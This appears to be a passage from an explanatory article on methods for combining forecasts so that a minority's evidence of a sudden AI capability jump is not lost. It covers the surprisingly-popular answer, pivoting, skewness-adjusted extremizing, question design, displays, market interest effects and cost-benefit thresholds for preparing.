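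Some forecasters may have private evidence of a jump, but that evidence barely affects the crowd's average. One way to recover it is to ask each forecaster for their own answer and a guess at what the others will say.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method for yes/no questions. Each person answers the question and predicts what share of the group will say yes. The organizer then compares the average prediction with the actual share and chooses the answer that got more support than predicted.

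For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to say yes. Both groups therefore predict many yes answers, and "no" is more popular than predicted.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 90% would say yes if it were, but 60% would if it weren't. People who know these figures, but aren't sure whether it is the capital, will predict that between 60% and 90% say yes. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so 60% say yes, which is fewer than predicted. The shortfall points to the right answer, no, even though most people said yes.

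Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. Overall, it made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals, but only 14% fewer on general knowledge.

The art questions are the most similar to forecasts of AI jumps. Most people know that few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so they hesitate to guess a high price. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly putting it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. In effect, the method chose a high price if about 25% of the votes favored it, instead of requiring 50%. Forecasters also know that jumps are rare, so most of them could vote against one despite evidence for it.

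However, the method produces a yes or a no rather than a probability, so it can't distinguish a 10% chance of an AI jump from a 40% chance. That difference may matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to prepare.

### Pivoting away from the shared estimate

Palley and Soll's *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* proposes a method called pivoting, which uses people's guesses about each other's forecasts to correct forecasts of quantities, such as test scores. The nine forecasters described earlier gave equal weight to a trend of 40 and to private estimates that averaged 60, so their average forecast was 50.

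Forecasters can also be asked to guess the average of the others' forecasts. Someone who expects a score of 50 should also expect the others' private estimates to average 50. The others will combine those estimates with the trend's 40, so the best guess for their average forecast is 45. That guess is 5 points closer to the trend than the person's own forecast, which shows that the private evidence favors a score above the trend.

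If f is the average forecast and g is the average guess, the simplest correction, called the minimal pivot, is

f + (f − g) = 50 + 5 = 55

Rilling's "neutral pivot" adds twice the gap, which gives 60. The best estimate from all the evidence was 58.

Rilling proves that, in a large crowd that fits the model, adding up to twice the gap never gives a higher expected squared error than the plain average, but adding more could. On the twelve sets of judgments described earlier, the neutral pivot was always more accurate than the mean, and on eight of them it was more accurate than every other method tested. In the experiment on biased coins where the mean was typically off by 12.8 points, the minimal pivot reduced the error to 10.7 and the neutral pivot to 9.4.

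Pivoting may help less with rare events. In an appendix to *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll report that the minimal pivot tended to work best for coins that landed heads about half the time, and less well for coins that nearly always landed the same way. The minimal pivot can also give impossible probabilities, such as −2% when the average forecast is 5% and people guess that others will say 12%.

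### Finding the right center for extremizing

*Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs* (Peker and Wilkening, 2022) estimates the crowd's prior using people's guesses about the average of others' forecasts, then moves the combined forecast further from that prior. A person with no private evidence will forecast the prior and expect others to average the same number, so the prior should be the point where people's own forecasts equal their guesses about others.

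Peker and Wilkening estimate the prior by fitting a straight line that predicts each person's guess of others' average forecast from that person's own forecast. Suppose the line predicts that people who give a jump a 10% chance will guess that others average 10%, and that people who give it 40% will guess 22%. The estimated prior is then 10%, where the forecast and the predicted guess are equal. If the crowd's average forecast is 20%, doubling its distance from the prior in log odds raises it to 36%. Doubling its distance from 50% instead would lower it to 6%.

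Peker and Wilkening's preliminary tests covered 910 tasks about science, state capitals, art prices and American football. The table shows how often the average forecast was on the correct side of each center.

| Statements | Correct side of 50% | Correct side of the estimated prior |
|---|---|---|
| 437 true statements | 416 | 270 |
| 473 false statements | 210 | 433 |
| All 910 | 626 (69%) | 703 (77%) |

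The estimated prior was the better center overall, and extremizing from it improved calibration. But it did much worse on true statements, because these crowds leaned toward "true" and the estimated priors were usually above 50%. With a crowd that leans against AI jumps, the method might instead produce too many false alarms. It also assumes that, relative to the prior, evidence for the event is on average as strong as evidence against it, which may not hold for AI jumps.

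### Informed minorities

Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, look for an informed minority by measuring skewness, or how lopsided the forecasts are, which doesn't require asking people about each other. If most people say 20% and a few say 90%, the forecasts have a long tail on the high side and the skewness is positive.

Forecasts near 0% are lopsided even without a distinct minority, because they have more room to vary upward. Powell and colleagues therefore subtract the skewness they would expect from a standard smooth curve, the beta distribution, with the same mean and variance. If m is the mean forecast and s is the remaining skewness, their formula is

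log odds = a + b · logit(m) + c · ∛s

The values of a, b and c are estimated from past questions. If minorities tended to be right on those questions, c is positive and the formula moves the forecast toward the minority view, while a negative c moves it away.

Powell and colleagues tested the formula on 462 geopolitical events from the Good Judgment Project and 500 general knowledge statements. Lower Brier scores are better.

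| Method | Geopolitical events | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.098 | 0.171 |
| Extremized mean | 0.061 | 0.107 |
| Extremized mean with skewness | 0.046 | 0.098 |

The formula needs a lot of data. As a rule of thumb, it should improve on ordinary extremizing if there are at least 30 past events with 30 forecasts each. The more accurate methods also tended to be further off when they were wrong.

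The formula could still lower the forecast for an AI jump. Powell and colleagues found that values of about −1, 4 and 2 for a, b and c worked well on their data, but they advise users to fit their own. Suppose 85 of 100 forecasters give a jump a 20% chance and the other 15 give it 90%. The mean is about 31%. With Powell and colleagues' values, the formula gives 11%, or 1% without the skewness term. The skewness term restores some of the minority's influence, but extremizing lowers the forecast by more.

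The formula can even adjust for a minority of high forecasts as if they were low. If 80 people say 3% and 20 say 40%, the forecasts are less skewed than the beta distribution with the same mean and variance, so s is negative and the skewness term moves the combined forecast further toward zero.

### Trying these methods on AI questions

None of these tests used AI questions. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did ask people to guess their peers' forecasts, including one about when digital minds (computers with experiences of their own) will arrive. The AI research and policy experts thought their group's median answer would be 32%, but it was 50%. If we treat these figures as averages, a minimal pivot would raise the 50% to 68%. But the survey used the guesses to help set participants' pay and to compare groups, and nobody can yet check whether 68% is a better forecast than 50%.

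LEAP's organizers also ask panelists about others' views, but in a form that doesn't allow pivoting. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) quotes a question on what percentage of panelists will say, at the end of 2030, that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress best matches what happened. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* points out that a panelist who is 51% sure that 30% will choose "slow" gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure. To pivot, the organizers would also need each panelist's own probability for each scenario.

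Forecasters should guess what others think before they see the crowd's forecast. On Metaculus they can see the median forecast, according to *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023), so they could simply copy it as their guess. The guesses would then reveal little about their private evidence.

A panel could test all these methods by asking each person for one extra number on ordinary AI questions with deadlines a few months away. But like extremizing, these methods can't reveal a powerful unreleased model that nobody on the panel knows about.

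### Questions that let forecasters describe a jump

Forecasters can't report a possible jump if the question doesn't ask about the part of the distribution where it lies. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of a score near 40 and a 20% chance of one near 90, with a standard deviation of 5 around each. LEAP asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which here are 38, 42 and 48. These numbers don't show the possible jump. Asking for the 95th percentile too would reveal it, because the answer would be 93.

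Another way to learn how uncertain people are is to let each person give several answers. Ugander, Drapeau and Guestrin propose this in *The Wisdom of Multiple Guesses* as a way to make combined estimates more accurate, or to get the same accuracy from fewer people.

Organizers can also ask forecasters for the chance that a score will pass each of several thresholds. The forecaster in the example would give 22% for a score above 50, 20% for one above 60, 20% for one above 80, and 10% for one above 90. The chance barely falls between 50 and 80, so this person expects either ordinary progress or a large leap. Organizers can also use the answers to spot careless forecasts, since a score above 80 can't be more likely than one above 60. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* weights each person's forecasts by how consistent their answers to related questions are.

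If the possible jump depends on something specific, such as a new training method, it is better to ask forecasters about that directly. They can give the chance that the method works, the score they expect if it does, and the score they expect if it doesn't. Their answers also help show whether they disagree about whether the method will work or about how much it would change the score. One drawback is that only one of the two expected scores can ever be checked against a result.

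Questions should also give forecasters accurate, current facts. Epoch AI found that some respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, its estimate of the test's theoretical maximum. On SWE-bench Verified, some based their forecasts on a best score of 55%, although o3 had already reached about 72%. This was probably because the organizers updated the reference figures several weeks after the survey opened.

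### Displays that keep the jump visible

A website that shows only a median can hide all the information these questions collect. A linear pool would keep a minority's forecast visible. To show when jumps might happen, the site can plot a random sample of individual forecasters' paths instead of one average line, or report the probability the crowd gives to a gain above a stated size in any single year.

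The display should also drop forecasts that people haven't updated since an important result, such as OpenAI's announcement of o3 during the AI Digest survey. A median that mixes forecasts from before and after such an announcement describes neither group well.

A forecasting site could ask everyone to confirm or change their forecast after a major AI release, and leave out anyone who doesn't reply within, say, a month. But on a question with few forecasters, dropping half of them could move the median a long way by chance. The site could instead give older forecasts less weight, which improved accuracy on Metaculus in the past.

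### Interest and shorter contracts

In prediction markets, unlikely events can stay overpriced because traders don't want to lock up their money. Suppose an AI breakthrough has a 2% chance, and traders who care only about expected profit can earn 4% a year elsewhere. They will bet against the breakthrough only if its market price is far enough above 2% to make up for the lost interest.

| Time until the contract pays | Lowest price at which betting against the event is worthwhile |
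|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 cents |
| 1 year | 6 cents |
| 5 years | 19 cents |

A five-year contract could therefore trade at 15 cents without attracting traders to correct the price. If the exchange paid 4% interest on the money behind each bet, betting against the event would be worthwhile at any price above 2 cents.

Shorter contracts reduce the same problem. An exchange could replace a single contract on a breakthrough by 2030 with one for each year. Their earlier results would also provide data for measuring calibration. But this would split trading among several contracts, and a trader with evidence about 2029 couldn't use it until that year's contract opened.

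Kalshi prices are better calibrated near the outcome, but traders also have more information by then, so this doesn't show how much paying traders interest or shortening contracts would help. Both changes would mostly lower the prices of contracts on unlikely AI breakthroughs. That would make the prices more accurate, but it wouldn't help traders foresee jumps.

### False alarms and small probabilities

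Several of these corrections raise the forecast chance of a jump, so they also produce more false alarms. *2025 in AI predictions* reviewed predictions about 2025 made from 2023 onward and found that most overestimated advances in AI capabilities. The sample was informal, and people who make bold public predictions are more likely to expect fast progress. But the review shows how easily someone could overpredict jumps by listening only to the boldest forecasters.

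A false alarm doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was wrong, because an event with a 12% chance should fail to happen about seven times in eight.

A decision-maker doesn't need to think a jump is likely before preparing for it. As Powell and colleagues note, using 50% as the cutoff for action assumes that both kinds of error are equally costly. In general, preparing is worthwhile if

chance of the event × loss avoided > cost of preparing

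Suppose a bank could spend $1 million on extra security that would save it $20 million if the Epoch index passed 190 within a year. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 5%. At a 12% chance, the expected saving is $2.4 million. If the bank faced ten such decisions, it would spend $10 million and save about $24 million on average, even though about nine of the ten preparations would turn out unnecessary.

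A large possible loss isn't a reason for the bank to raise the probability, since the calculation already includes the loss. The bank should check whether uncertainty about the probability affects the decision. In the earlier table, the chance of a score above 190 ranged from 4% to 21%, depending on the rate of jumps. At a cost of $1 million, the bank should prepare unless the rate is close to the lowest in the table. Preparing would be worthwhile at every rate in the table if the security cost $100,000, and at none of them if it cost $5 million.
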